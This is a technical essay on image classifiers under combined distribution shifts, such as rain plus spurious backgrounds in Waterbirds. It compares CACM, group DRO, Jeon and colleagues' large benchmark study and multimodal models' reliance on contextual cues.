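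A more direct test adds rain only to the background, leaving the bird sharp and dry, in images where the two conflict. If the rain doesn't weaken the background cue, accuracy should stay at its clear-weather level, which is 84.1% in the model. If rain weakens the background cue as much as it weakens the bird cue, accuracy should rise to 93.3%, because the background is misleading in these images. These predictions differ by about 9 points, compared with half a point on matching backgrounds, where Adhikari and Mopuri's test would mostly measure the difference.

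With Waterbirds, an experimenter can add rain to the scene before pasting in the bird, so that the blur doesn't spread across the bird's outline. Editing the image is also safer than trying to remove the background's influence inside the network. Wang and Lu found that this influence spreads to other locations. In a typical case, replacing the features at the background's original location stopped undoing its effect about 60% of the way through the network.

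Applying the same rain to the bird alone would show how much of the bird's signal is lost. Both tests should add the rain after the image is resized to the network's input size. In Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments, blur and noise had almost no effect on three models when applied to the full-size image, because shrinking the image afterwards removed most of the damage.

Rain on the background alone could also lower accuracy on the conflicting images. Neither version of the model predicts this result, which would suggest that rainy scenery distracts the network just because it is unfamiliar, much as ordinary scenery distracted the network trained only on grey.

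## Should a classifier still ignore the background when the object is hard to see?

When rain hides a bird, it may be reasonable for a classifier to rely more on the scenery. In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) object to the usual division of cues into reliable and spurious ones, because the same cue can mislead in one context and be needed in another. Their main example is a self-driving car that can use the speed of the car in the next lane as a cue. It shouldn't follow that car through a red light, but it should brake if that car brakes at a crosswalk, because there may be a pedestrian it can't see. They argue that the background is likewise misleading when the object is clear but useful when the object is hidden or ambiguous.

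### Corrupted Waterbirds

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which they randomly cropped and blurred 5% of the birds. The blur, with a radius of 20, is far stronger than the 7-by-7 averaging in the weather benchmark. They defined groups by bird, background and whether the bird is corrupted, which makes eight groups instead of four.

| Method | Information about corruption in training | Worst-group accuracy |
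|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 67% |
| Group DRO | None | 60% |
| Group DRO with context labels | Every image | 73% |
| Two-stage method | 10% of images | 72.8% |

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, and the groups here are the four pairings of bird and background. A network that relies on the background has a high loss on waterbirds on land, so this training pushes it to use the bird instead.

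The pressure to ignore the background probably explains why group DRO did worse than ordinary training. About 95% of the birds in each of the four groups are clear, so each group's loss mostly reflects clear birds. The network learns to ignore the background and then has little information to use when the bird is blurred. With context labels, the corrupted birds form their own groups, so their loss is no longer averaged with that of the clear birds.

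The differences may be less reliable than they look. If the test set has its usual size, it contains only about 32 corrupted waterbirds on water. If that is the worst group, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 8 points, which is larger than the gap between ERM and group DRO. Ghosal and colleagues don't report which group was worst or how much the scores varied between runs.

### The two groups missing from the score

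The published scores cover only six of the eight groups. Ghosal and colleagues leave out corrupted waterbirds on land and corrupted landbirds on water because the correct label is impossible to identify in those two groups and accuracy is very low.

Leaving out corrupted birds in mismatched scenery favours classifiers that switch to the background. Suppose corruption makes a bird unrecognisable. A classifier that follows the background is right on all the corrupted birds in matching scenery and wrong on all the others. A classifier that ignores the background and guesses is right half the time in all four corrupted groups. The published score counts only the matching corrupted groups, so the first classifier gets 100% on corrupted birds and the second gets 50%. With all eight groups included, the first classifier's worst-group accuracy would be 0%. Averaged over the four corrupted groups,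 both classifiers score 50%.

The comparison therefore measures how using the background helps with blurred birds but not how it hurts. That would suit an application in which blurred birds nearly always appear in their usual scenery, as they do in the training set. In the test set, however, Ghosal and colleagues made background and bird uncorrelated. Group DRO may score 60% partly because it doesn't guess from the background, which doesn't help overall on this test set.

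### The two-stage method

Ghosal and colleagues' method, Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction, first predicts which cues in an image are reliable and then uses them to classify the image.

For the birds, the first stage is a ResNet-50 that learns to recognise corruption from labels on 10% of the training images. It then labels the remaining 90%. If the bird is clear, the method uses an outline of the bird to mark the background pixels as spurious. The second stage trains a classifier on copies of each image that have the same label but random noise in the marked pixels, so the classifier can't rely on those pixels. At test time the method again makes several noisy copies and averages the classifier's scores.

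The first stage was 99.9% accurate with labels on 10% of the images and 95.3% accurate with labels on 1%. If the evaluation set has the usual mix, the second figure is barely better than the 95% accuracy of always answering "clear". Replacing the first stage with the true context labels gave a final accuracy of 73%, so the first stage's errors had almost no effect on the final result.

The method needs more than the 10% figure suggests, because it also uses the bird's true outline in every image, including the test images. Group DRO with context labels does not need outlines.

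### A simplified case with two contexts

Ghosal and colleagues also analyse a setting in which the best possible accuracies are easy to calculate. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and there are two contexts. One feature, $x_1$, is equally informative in both. Another, $x_2$, is very informative in the first context but noisy and reversed in the second:

$$x_1 \sim \mathcal N(\mu y,\sigma^2 I)$$

$$x_2 \sim \begin{cases}\mathcal N(\mu y,\gamma\sigma^2 I) & \text{in context 1}\\ \mathcal N(-\mu y,\sigma^2 I/\gamma) & \text{in context 2}\end{cases}$$

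Here $\mu$ is the signal, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\gamma$ a number below 1. A third feature indicates the context. With $\gamma = 1/4$ and a signal of length $\sigma$, linear classifiers with unlimited training data would have these accuracies:

| Classifier | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, with nearly all training data from context 1 | 98.7% | 35.5% |
| $x_1$ only, the solution of IRM and of group DRO with context labels | 84.1% | 84.1% |
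| Both features in context 1, only $x_1$ in context 2 | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Best separate classifier for each context | 98.7% | 86.8% |

The third row is what the two-stage method aims for, assuming it always recognises the context. Separate classifiers do slightly better because each can learn to use the cue in its own context, even where the cue is reversed. But with limited data, the classifier for the rare context has few examples to learn from. If that context supplies 5% of the data, Ghosal and colleagues' bound on its estimation error is about 4.5 times as large as the bound for the two-stage method, which learns $x_1$ from both contexts.

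In the theory, $x_1$ stays equally clear and the link between $x_2$ and the label changes, whereas the corruption in Corrupted Waterbirds weakens the core features and leaves the link between background and label unchanged. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of recognising contexts, but it doesn't show that a classifier should trust the background when the bird is blurred.

### A car that needs to know its last move

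Ghosal and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment avoids the problem of the missing groups. In this simulated task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The controller learns by imitating 100 expert runs. If it is given the expert's previous action as an input, it may learn to repeat that action instead of responding to the car's position and velocity.

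Ghosal and colleagues added heavy noise to the velocity in some parts of the task. There the controller can't tell from the velocity whether the car is moving uphill or downhill, but the previous action helps it recover the direction. A run that fails to reach the goal scores −200. The average reward over 10 runs was −170.4 for a controller that never saw the previous action, −194 for one that always saw it and −139.5 for the two-stage method. Group DRO with context labels scored −188.3, possibly because a low worst-group loss in imitation doesn't guarantee good driving.

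The score in this experiment covers the whole task, and the previous action is still informative at test time. The experiment is therefore better evidence than Corrupted Waterbirds that always ignoring a cue can lower performance.

### When should the background tip the decision?

The answer depends on how clear the bird is and how often the background agrees with it. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that, within each class, the bird's appearance is unrelated to the background. Let $q$ be the probability that a bird is a waterbird judging by its appearance alone, and let $a$ be the share of images in which the background matches the bird. If the bird looks like a waterbird but is on land, Bayes' rule gives the odds

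$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{appearance, land})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{appearance, land})}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

The first factor is the evidence from the bird and the second the evidence from the background. The resulting probabilities of a waterbird are:

| Clarity of the bird, $q$ | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 39% | 7% |
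| 80% | 80% | 63% | 17% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 84% |

The background should override the bird's appearance when $a$ is greater than $q$. For a bird with 80% clarity, it should do so at 95% agreement, but at 70% it should only lower the classifier's confidence. If every bird had 80% clarity, ignoring the background would reduce accuracy from 95% to 80% at 95% agreement and would not change accuracy at 70%. If a bird's clarity is above 95%, the classifier should follow the bird's appearance even at 95% agreement.

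In weather Waterbirds, the test agreement is 50%, so the background factor is 1 and ignoring the background does not reduce accuracy, however heavy the rain is. This is the main reply to Ghosal and colleagues' objection, and it also applies to their own test set. "Ignoring" here means giving the scenery no influence on the label. A network may still need the surrounding pixels to find the bird's outline, especially where blur mixes the colours of bird and scenery.

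The background agrees with the bird's label in 95% of the training images, so a network that follows the background when the bird is dark and unclear is making the best decision for those data. Nothing in the training data indicates that the agreement will fall to 50%.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, estimate the new agreement from unlabelled test images. Their network predicts the label $y$ and the attribute $z$ together, and they reweight its predictions by how much more or less common each pair has become:

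$$p_{\text{test}}(y,z\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{train}}(y,z\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(y,z)}{p_{\text{train}}(y,z)}.$$

The classifiers were trained on digits with a strong link between colour and label, then tested at 21 strengths of that link, from full agreement to full reversal. ERM got steadily worse as the link moved away from its training value, while classifiers built to ignore colour performed about the same throughout. The adapted classifiers did better than both at most strengths. When colour and label were independent, they tied with the best colour-ignoring classifier, as Bayes' rule predicts.

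The reweighting assumes that images with a given label and attribute look the same in training and at test time. Rain breaks that assumption, so the method could misjudge how often bird and background match at test time in weather Waterbirds.

### Hidden confounding and the use of every available cue

Results on tabular data seem to support using more cues, even when the distribution shifts. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health and employment. Models that used all available features were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to features that influence the outcome.

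*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes this to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the outcome. State economic policy, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When such a variable changes between domains, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome can change too. A feature that doesn't influence the outcome can still help if it carries information about the hidden variable. In a simulation, a model without such a feature learned that the outcome falls as an input rises, although within every domain the outcome rises with that input. Adding a stand-in for the hidden variable improved the predictions.

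Their results on real data are less favourable to using everything. The table shows average accuracy in new domains for three kinds of model:

| Model | Causal features | Plus arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network trained with ERM | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the arguably causal features. Adding the rest improves XGBoost by 0.3 points and slightly hurts the other two models. The evidence for hidden confounding in these datasets is also indirect, since Reddy and colleagues infer it from several kinds of shift that could have other causes.

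In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation for Nastl and Hardt's result. In the three datasets they examined, many non-causal features had almost the same relation to the outcome in every domain, so using them carried little risk. In their own simulation, a model with all features did better than a causal-only model when that relation stayed the same and worse when it reversed. Waterbirds deliberately breaks the link between background and label, so the tabular results give little reason to use the background there.

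Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, calculate how much a stand-in for a hidden cause can be disturbed before a model does better without it. In their example, the outcome is the sum of a recorded cause, a hidden cause and noise. The stand-in equals the hidden cause minus the recorded one, plus its own noise. Each cause and noise term has variance 1. For a model fitted to undisturbed data, including the stand-in reduces the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5. If extra noise with variance $\delta^2$ then disturbs the stand-in, the error becomes $1.5+\delta^2/4$, so leaving it out is better once $\delta^2$ exceeds 2.

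Zuo and Wang's method learns from several training domains when to drop such a variable, and it decides for a new domain using only that domain's inputs. In their example, the extra noise shows up as a larger variance. But lakes and forests look the same when they no longer match the birds, so detecting that change requires recognising at least some of the birds, and in weather Waterbirds every test bird is in the rain.

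## Do larger and newer studies find combined shifts harder?

ERM's 29-point drop from weather on Waterbirds comes from one dataset and one research group. In a much larger study, Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods on eight datasets and trained more than 100,000 models. They found that combined shifts are harder than single ones on average, but that a second shift adds almost no difficulty once a spurious correlation is present. The two results seem to conflict, but much of the difference probably comes from how each group built and scored its tests.

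### Sampling images by attribute

Kaur and colleagues mostly edit images to create a shift, while Jeon and colleagues mostly select them. Jeon and colleagues start from a dataset that lists several attributes for every image. They use one attribute as the label and three others as candidates for a shift, then draw a training set in which these attributes have the frequencies they want. They use the three basic shifts of Wiles and colleagues: spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift. Applying these alone, in pairs or all together gives seven settings.

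Each of the three basic shifts can affect any of the three attributes, which gives 9 cases. Each of the three pairs of shifts can be assigned to two different attributes in 6 ways, which adds 18 cases, and combining all three shifts adds another 6. That makes 33 cases per dataset, or 165 for the five datasets that Jeon and colleagues control in this way. These are dSprites (flat shapes), Shapes3D (rendered solids), small NORB (toys), CelebA (celebrities' faces) and DeepFashion (clothes). Three real-world datasets with their existing splits bring the total to 168 pairs of training and test sets.

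In the controlled test sets, every combination of label and attributes is equally common, so the spurious correlation disappears but doesn't reverse. In training, only 1% of the images are counterexamples to the correlation, compared with 5% in Waterbirds.

Take dSprites, where the task is to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart. Suppose that colour has the spurious correlation and the background has the unseen data shift. In training, squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, apart from the counterexamples. The background is orange or green but never purple, and all three sizes are equally common. The training set has 1,091 images, so about 11 are counterexamples. The test set has 810 images, ten for each of the 81 combinations of shape, colour, background and size:

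| Test images | Orange or green background | Purple background |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the shape as in training | 180 | 90 |
| Colour conflicts with the shape | 360 | 180 |

A network that classifies by colour alone gets a third of these images right. A purple background can't lower that score as long as the network can still detect the colour.

### What the large study found

Average accuracy falls as the number of shifts rises. Spurious correlation is the hardest of the three shifts, harder even than the other two combined. Unseen data shift is the next hardest, followed by low-data drift. Those two together lower accuracy more than either does alone, but adding one of them to a spurious correlation barely changes accuracy.

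This comparison rests mainly on dSprites and CelebA. On some of the other datasets, Jeon and colleagues ran short of suitable images, and the training sets came out very unequal:

| Training set | dSprites | CelebA | Shapes3D | Small NORB | DeepFashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1,091 | 227 | 65 | 127 | 97 |
| Spurious correlation (SC) | 1,091 | 227 | 65 | 127 | 97 |
| Low-data drift (LDD) | 1,080 | 224 | 624 | 1,600 | 112 |
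| Unseen data shift (UDS) | 1,080 | 224 | 192 | 500 | 96 |
| SC and LDD | 1,091 | 227 | 158 | 324 | 99 |
| SC and UDS | 1,091 | 227 | 49 | 101 | 101 |
| LDD and UDS | 1,080 | 224 | 468 | 1,280 | 98 |
| All three | 1,091 | 227 | 119 | 259 | 92 |

On small NORB, adding low-data drift to a spurious correlation raises the number of training images from 127 to 324, and the extra images could hide any added difficulty from combining the shifts. DeepFashion's training sets are nearly equal in size, but its test set has only 80 images, so one network's accuracy has a standard error of up to 5.6 percentage points.

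The training sets are also small for a study of this scale. Each CelebA training set has 227 photographs, of which two or three are counterexamples, whereas Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, including 240 counterexamples. Jeon and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiments with half as many images and with one and a half times as many. The overall trend stayed similar, but even the largest set had only 340 photographs.

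### Was there any accuracy left to lose?

A classifier that already relies on the shortcut for most images has little to lose from a second shift, as in the simple model of the coloured digits. On the dSprites test images, a network that follows colour on a share $s$ and shape on the rest has an accuracy of

$$\frac{s}{3} + (1-s).$$

If an unfamiliar background makes the network misread a share $d$ of the shapes it uses, accuracy falls by $(1-s)d$. With $s = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$, the network scores 40% under the spurious correlation alone and 39% under both shifts. The same backgrounds would lower the accuracy of a network that always uses the shape by 10 points. This explains why an unseen background might lower accuracy on its own but barely lower it further when there is also a spurious correlation.

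Two choices in Jeon and colleagues' study make networks more likely to rely on the shortcut. The training data has so few counterexamples that a network gains little by learning the shape. They also tune on validation data with the same correlation as the training data. If they set aside a fifth of the 1,091 dSprites images for validation, only about two of those 218 are counterexamples, so the validation score would hardly change if a network relied on colour. Kaur and colleagues tuned on test-like data, and their ERM network still had 66% accuracy on the worst group of the original Waterbirds, which left plenty of room for accuracy to fall when the weather changed.

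But a lack of room for accuracy to fall further can't be the whole explanation. On Kaur and colleagues' images of toys, ERM was still far above chance with the lighting shift alone, yet changing the azimuth as well lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points.

### An unfamiliar value or a hidden object

Rain blurs and dims the bird, but most of the second shifts in Jeon and colleagues' study leave the object as clear as before. A heart has the same outline on purple as on green, and a face is still visible when it smiles. The smallest dSprites shapes are 80% of the size of the largest. A new azimuth shows a toy from another side, but the picture stays sharp. In the two-cue model, a second shift greatly reduces accuracy when it weakens the evidence from the object and leaves the misleading cue intact. This would fit both the small loss on the toys and the large one on Waterbirds.

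There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Jeon and colleagues come closest to testing it in an appendix, where they apply random noise, snow or an elastic distortion to CelebA faces and treat the presence or absence of each effect as an attribute. Noise could then go with one gender in training while snow appears only at test time. They chart the results for each method and shift but draw no conclusion from them. The spurious cue in this setup is itself a corruption of the face, so the test differs from one in which the cue is a lake in the background and the bird is blurred. They also caution that some of the methods train on artificially altered images, which might prepare a network for these effects.

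### Averages and worst groups

The choice of metric also matters. Jeon and colleagues report average accuracy, while Kaur and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. If the 29-point loss were confined to waterbirds on land, which make up 642 of the 5,794 test images, average accuracy would fall by only 3.2 points. The true drop in average accuracy was probably larger, because rain should hurt other groups too.

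The share of test images with the unfamiliar value also differs. Every test image in weather Waterbirds has rain, but only a third of those in the dSprites example have a purple background. If purple lowered accuracy by 29 points on the images whose colour conflicts with the shape and had no effect on the rest, average accuracy would fall by 6.4 points. On CelebA, where each attribute has two values, a quarter of the test images have both the unseen value and a conflicting cue, so the same loss would lower the average by about 7 points.

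Scoring of this kind makes a loss look smaller whether or not a spurious correlation is present, so it can't explain why unseen data shift adds to the loss from low-data drift but not to the loss from a spurious correlation. Reliance on the shortcut explains that pattern better. Even 6 or 7 points would be more than the "almost no" loss that Jeon and colleagues describe, so I doubt that scoring alone reconciles the two studies.

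Jeon and colleagues also average over many methods when they compare shifts, while the 29-point loss is for ERM alone. Mixup lost only a third as much on the same test.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline numbers make it seem. Kaur and colleagues' results on toys and, to a lesser extent, digits fit the pattern in the larger study. Waterbirds is the exception, most plausibly because the rain hides the bird.

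### Multimodal models without further training

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven models that connect images with text, the newest of which are from 2024. They include CLIP, which matches images to captions, and GPT-4o, which answers questions about images. Without any training on the task, the seven models averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the real-world ones.

These scores are little help in judging whether a combination is harder than a single shift. The seven settings differ only in their training sets, which these models never see, so each model has the same score on a dataset in all seven. The wording of the question also has a large effect. LLaVA-1.5 scored between 49.0% and 86.4% on dSprites depending on the prompt, and Jeon and colleagues report the best result.

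The 32.2% mostly reflects unfamiliar subject matter. The real-world datasets are iWildCam (animals in front of automatic cameras), FMoW (land use in satellite images) and Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue samples). When Jeon and colleagues trained three of the models further on these datasets, accuracy rose steeply in most cases:

| Model | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6% to 91.1% | 16.3% to 72.7% | 51.1% to 95.3% |
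| Phi-3.5-vision | 9.9% to 91.2% | 10.9% to 77.0% | 66.7% to 93.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 1.9% to 12.1% | 18.2% to 41.2% | 68.0% to 99.9% |

Camelyon17 has only two classes, so a score near 50% is no better than guessing. Including Camelyon17 raises the real-world average, because the models averaged under 20% on each of the other two datasets.

### Newer models still use spurious cues

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *SpurLens*, measured how far five multimodal models depend on the surroundings of an object. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear near it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks real photographs by how clearly they show each of these cues. The researchers ask the model whether it sees the object, and compare the photographs at the top of the ranking with those at the bottom. They also repeat the test on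 photographs without the object, to see how often the model reports it anyway. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, they found:

| Model | Recognises object, cue present | Recognises object, cue absent | Reports missing object, cue present | Reports missing object, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
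| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The table probably overstates the effect of a typical cue, because Hosseini and colleagues keep only the cue with the largest effect for each object and model. Still, a comparison with a random baseline suggests that the effects are real. Photographs without the cue may also differ in other ways, such as by showing the object from an odd angle.

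Qwen3.5, a small model from February 2026, is the newest of the five. It depends less on the cues than Qwen2-VL on COCO but more on a selection of ImageNet classes. On those classes, removing the cue lowers its recognition by 13.8 points and Qwen2-VL's by 6.7. The researchers warn against ranking models by these numbers, and two models from one family are too few to show a trend. Warning a model in the prompt about the cue didn't help much. When the researchers named the strongest cue to Qwen2-VL, its drop on a set of hard ImageNet images grew from 6.2 points to 8.1.

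One of their experiments resembles a combined shift. They deleted the parts of each image that contained the object before three of the models processed the image, and then asked whether the object was there. On COCO, Qwen2-VL answered yes for 35.3% of the images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The cue made a difference of 20 percentage points, compared with 12 in ordinary photographs without the object. The difference also grew for the other two models. In log-odds, however, the effect of the cue shrank for all three, from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen2-VL. So whether hiding the object strengthens the cue depends on the scale, as it did for the digits. The shape of the deleted region may also reveal what the object was.

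*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests a wider range of cues. It contains 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one realistic question and ten synthetic ones. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. The researchers built the test from mistakes that GPT-4o made on other benchmarks, so it is hard by design and doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

Hosseini and colleagues consider Waterbirds too easy for multimodal models that haven't trained on it, so it may no longer be a good test for them. It may still be hard for CLIP, though. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports a method that raises the worst-group accuracy of one version of CLIP on Waterbirds by 44.6%. If this means percentage points, the model scored at most 55.4% without the method.

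### Cues and corruption, tested separately

Two 2026 papers also test multimodal models on corrupted images, but neither pairs the corruption with a known spurious cue. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* adapts ImageNet-C, a standard set of noise, blur, weather and digital effects, to these models. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* uses blur, noise, compression, overexposure and underexposure, each at three strengths. Its strongest underexposure keeps 35% of the brightness, slightly more than the 30% of lightness kept in the darkened Waterbirds images.

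No known published study tests a current multimodal model on images that combine a misleading background with weather or another corruption. The closest is Vankadaru and DuTell's experiment with blur and misleading expectations. It differs because blurring an image leaves the expectation intact but would blur a background such as a lake or forest along with the bird.

### Combined shifts that nobody designed

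In real-world data, several things usually change at once. In iWildCam, a new camera changes both the background and the mix of animals. If a species appeared mostly at one camera in training, a network may have learned to recognise it partly by the background. FMoW covers different regions and years, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* counts it as both a subpopulation shift and a domain shift. In Camelyon17, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, which may stain and collect its samples differently.

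The slides *WILDS ICML* present a collection of such datasets and give examples of the losses. On iWildCam, a model's macro F1 was 47.0% on cameras from its training data and 31.0% on new ones. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms for each species, then weights all species equally. On FMoW, accuracy was 55.7% in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa, the region where it was lowest.

Neither gap measures how much combining shifts lowers accuracy. African satellite images might be harder to classify even for a model trained mainly on them, and the 16-point gap on iWildCam combines the effects of new scenery and a different mix of animals. Jeon and colleagues use all three datasets with their existing splits, so they obtain overall accuracies but no separate loss for each shift. To separate the effects on iWildCam, someone could resample the images so that only the cameras change in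 one test, only the species mix changes in a second, and both change in a third. This would work less well for rare species, because many may have appeared at only a few cameras.

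## Which methods cope with both shifts, and what must they be told?

In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, their own method, CACM, copes best with both shifts but also needs the most information. It reaches 70.5% accuracy on the worst group of weather Waterbirds. CACM needs the background and weather of every training image, and someone has to specify how each attribute relates to the class. Other methods need less information, but researchers have tested several of them on only one of the two shifts at a time.

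| Family | What it does | Information it needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACM | Penalises dependence on each attribute | Attribute labels, and how each attribute relates to the class | Both shifts in the same images |
| Group reweighting | Gives rare groups more weight | The group of each training image | Both shifts in the same images |
| Augmentation | Trains on altered copies of the images | A choice of alterations | Both shifts in the same images |
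| Learned weather effects | Trains on copies with a learned change of conditions | Unlabelled images of each condition | Two independent shifts in the same images |
| Background swapping | Pastes objects onto other backgrounds | The position of the object in a few hundred images | A spurious correlation |
| Test-time adaptation | Adjusts the network to the test images | Unlabelled test images | Each shift separately, or different shifts in different images |

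### How CACM derives its constraints

CACM (Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization) uses a causal graph to derive an independence constraint for each attribute. If the graph implies that the attribute is independent of the core features, the network's representation must be independent of the attribute too. If not, CACM searches for other recorded variables, such as the label, that make the attribute and the core features independent when held fixed.

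For weather Waterbirds, this gives two constraints, independence from the weather overall and independence from the background within each class. Users who know that weather is an independent attribute and background a causal one can skip the graph and look up the constraint for each kind of attribute.

CACM then adds one weighted penalty per attribute to the average loss. For weather Waterbirds the total is

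$$\text{average loss}+\lambda_b\sum_{y}\text{MMD}\big(P(s\mid y,\text{land}),P(s\mid y,\text{water})\big)+\lambda_w\,\text{MMD}\big(P(s\mid\text{bright}),P(s\mid\text{dark})\big).$$

Here $s$ denotes the network's class scores, $y$ the class, and $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_w$ the weights of the two penalties. In theory the constraints apply to the internal representation, but Kaur and colleagues got better accuracy by applying them to the scores. The weather penalty compares only bright and dark images, because the training set has no rain.

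### Measuring a violation

The distance measure in these penalties, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two values. Kaur and colleagues use

$$k(u,v)=e^{-\gamma\lVert u-v\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 for distant ones. If $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $v$ and $v'$ are independent draws from $Q$, then

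$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v).$$

This is the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity between them. It is zero if the distributions are the same.

Suppose a network gives every waterbird on water a score of 1, but gives half of the waterbirds on land a 1 and half a 0. With $\gamma=1$, the similarity of the scores 0 and 1 is about 0.37. The average similarity is 1 among the birds on water and 0.68 both among those on land and between the two groups, so the squared MMD is about 0.32. If every waterbird on land scored 0, the squared MMD would rise to 1.26.

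MMD can also detect differences that leave the average unchanged. If one set of scores is always 0 and the other is −1 or +1 with equal probability, both average 0, but the squared MMD with $\gamma=1$ is 0.77. A smaller $\gamma$ makes MMD less sensitive to such differences. For a given spread of scores, when $\gamma$ is small enough, the squared MMD is roughly $2\gamma$ times the squared difference between the averages.

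Kaur and colleagues searched over $\gamma$ values of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. If the penalty is the squared MMD, as is usual, it has almost no effect at the smallest value. Even with the largest weight they tried, 100, a gap of 10 between the average scores would add only 0.02 to the loss. Some of their random settings for CACM were therefore probably close to ordinary training, and the search had to find those where the penalties made a difference.

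### One penalty per attribute or one group per combination

CACM needs enough images for each comparison its penalties make, but not for every combination of attributes. The background penalty compares the 56 waterbirds on land with the 1,057 on water, regardless of weather. The weather penalty compares about 2,400 bright images with about 2,400 dark ones.

However, separate penalties can miss a dependence on a combination of attributes. For example, a network may rely on the background only in dark images, where the bird is hard to see. The background penalty mixes those images with bright ones, so it measures a smaller difference.

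Reweighting needs a separate group for every combination of label and attribute values. Weather Waterbirds has 12 groups, and the four with rain are empty in training. Five attributes with two values each would make 64 groups, while a method that penalizes each attribute separately would need only five penalties. If one of the five were the background and the other four split the images as evenly as darkness does, the 56 waterbirds on land would be divided into 16 groups of three or four birds.

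Reweighting can't help an empty group, because it has no images to contribute to the loss. For the eight groups with images, weather labels barely change a balanced weighting. Darkness splits each original group in half, so waterbirds on land carry a quarter of the total weight with or without those labels. But if group DRO uses the labels, it must estimate each group's loss from half as many images.

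Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured the effect of empty groups. They trained networks on the original Waterbirds with and without the 240 birds in conflicting scenery:

| Method | Worst group, all training images | Worst group, no conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
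| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Both group-based methods beat ERM when trained on all the images and did worse than ERM when trained without the conflicting ones. Weather Waterbirds is less extreme, since its training set contains waterbirds on land, though none in the rain. Group DRO scored 53.1% there, 16 points above ERM, so learning from exceptions in dry weather seems to help somewhat with exceptions in the rain.

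### Where the labels come from

CACM uses attribute labels only in training, so the classifier receives just the image at test time. Many datasets already record suitable attributes. FMoW lists the year and region of each satellite image, and Camelyon17 lists the hospital each image came from.

The relation between attribute and class is harder to obtain. A statistical test can show whether the two are correlated, but data alone can reveal the kind of correlation only under special conditions, for example when someone has recorded every attribute and all the correlated ones are of the same kind. Otherwise, a person has to decide which kind of correlation it is.

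Kaur and colleagues classify the year in FMoW as independent and the region as confounded, because some types of land use are over-represented in certain regions. Overall independence is a valid constraint for both kinds of attribute, so a single constraint would suit the pair, as with background and weather. FMoW would therefore not test CACM's ability to give each attribute a different constraint.

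To check whether CACM does well only because it has more labels, Kaur and colleagues also gave the attribute labels to the existing methods. On an artificial dataset with five classes, they defined the training domains by the spurious attribute. The best existing method then scored 75.0%, while CACM scored 89.3%. Group DRO fell from 79.9% to 65.4%, so extra labels can hurt a method that uses them badly.

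In the additional Waterbirds experiment with four domains, DANN was the best existing method at 57.7%, well below CACM's 70.5%. Group DRO fell from 53.1% to 40.9%.

### CACM has more accuracy to lose

For CACM, unlike for ERM, the two shifts together cost more than the sum of their separate losses on the digits and toys:

| Test | ERM on digits | CACM on digits | ERM on toys | CACM on toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
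| Spurious correlation only | 30.9% | 70.4% | 65.5% | 85.4% |
| Independent shift only | 61.9% | 62.4% | 78.6% | 80.5% |
| Both | 25.2% | 54.1% | 64.0% | 69.6% |

If accuracy without either shift is taken as 75%, CACM loses 4.6 points on the digits under one shift alone and 12.6 under the other. Adding these losses predicts an accuracy of 57.8% under both shifts, but the measured accuracy is 54.1%, so the interaction is +3.7 points. The same calculation gives a negative interaction for all 15 existing methods, meaning that each loses less under both shifts than the sum of its separate losses.

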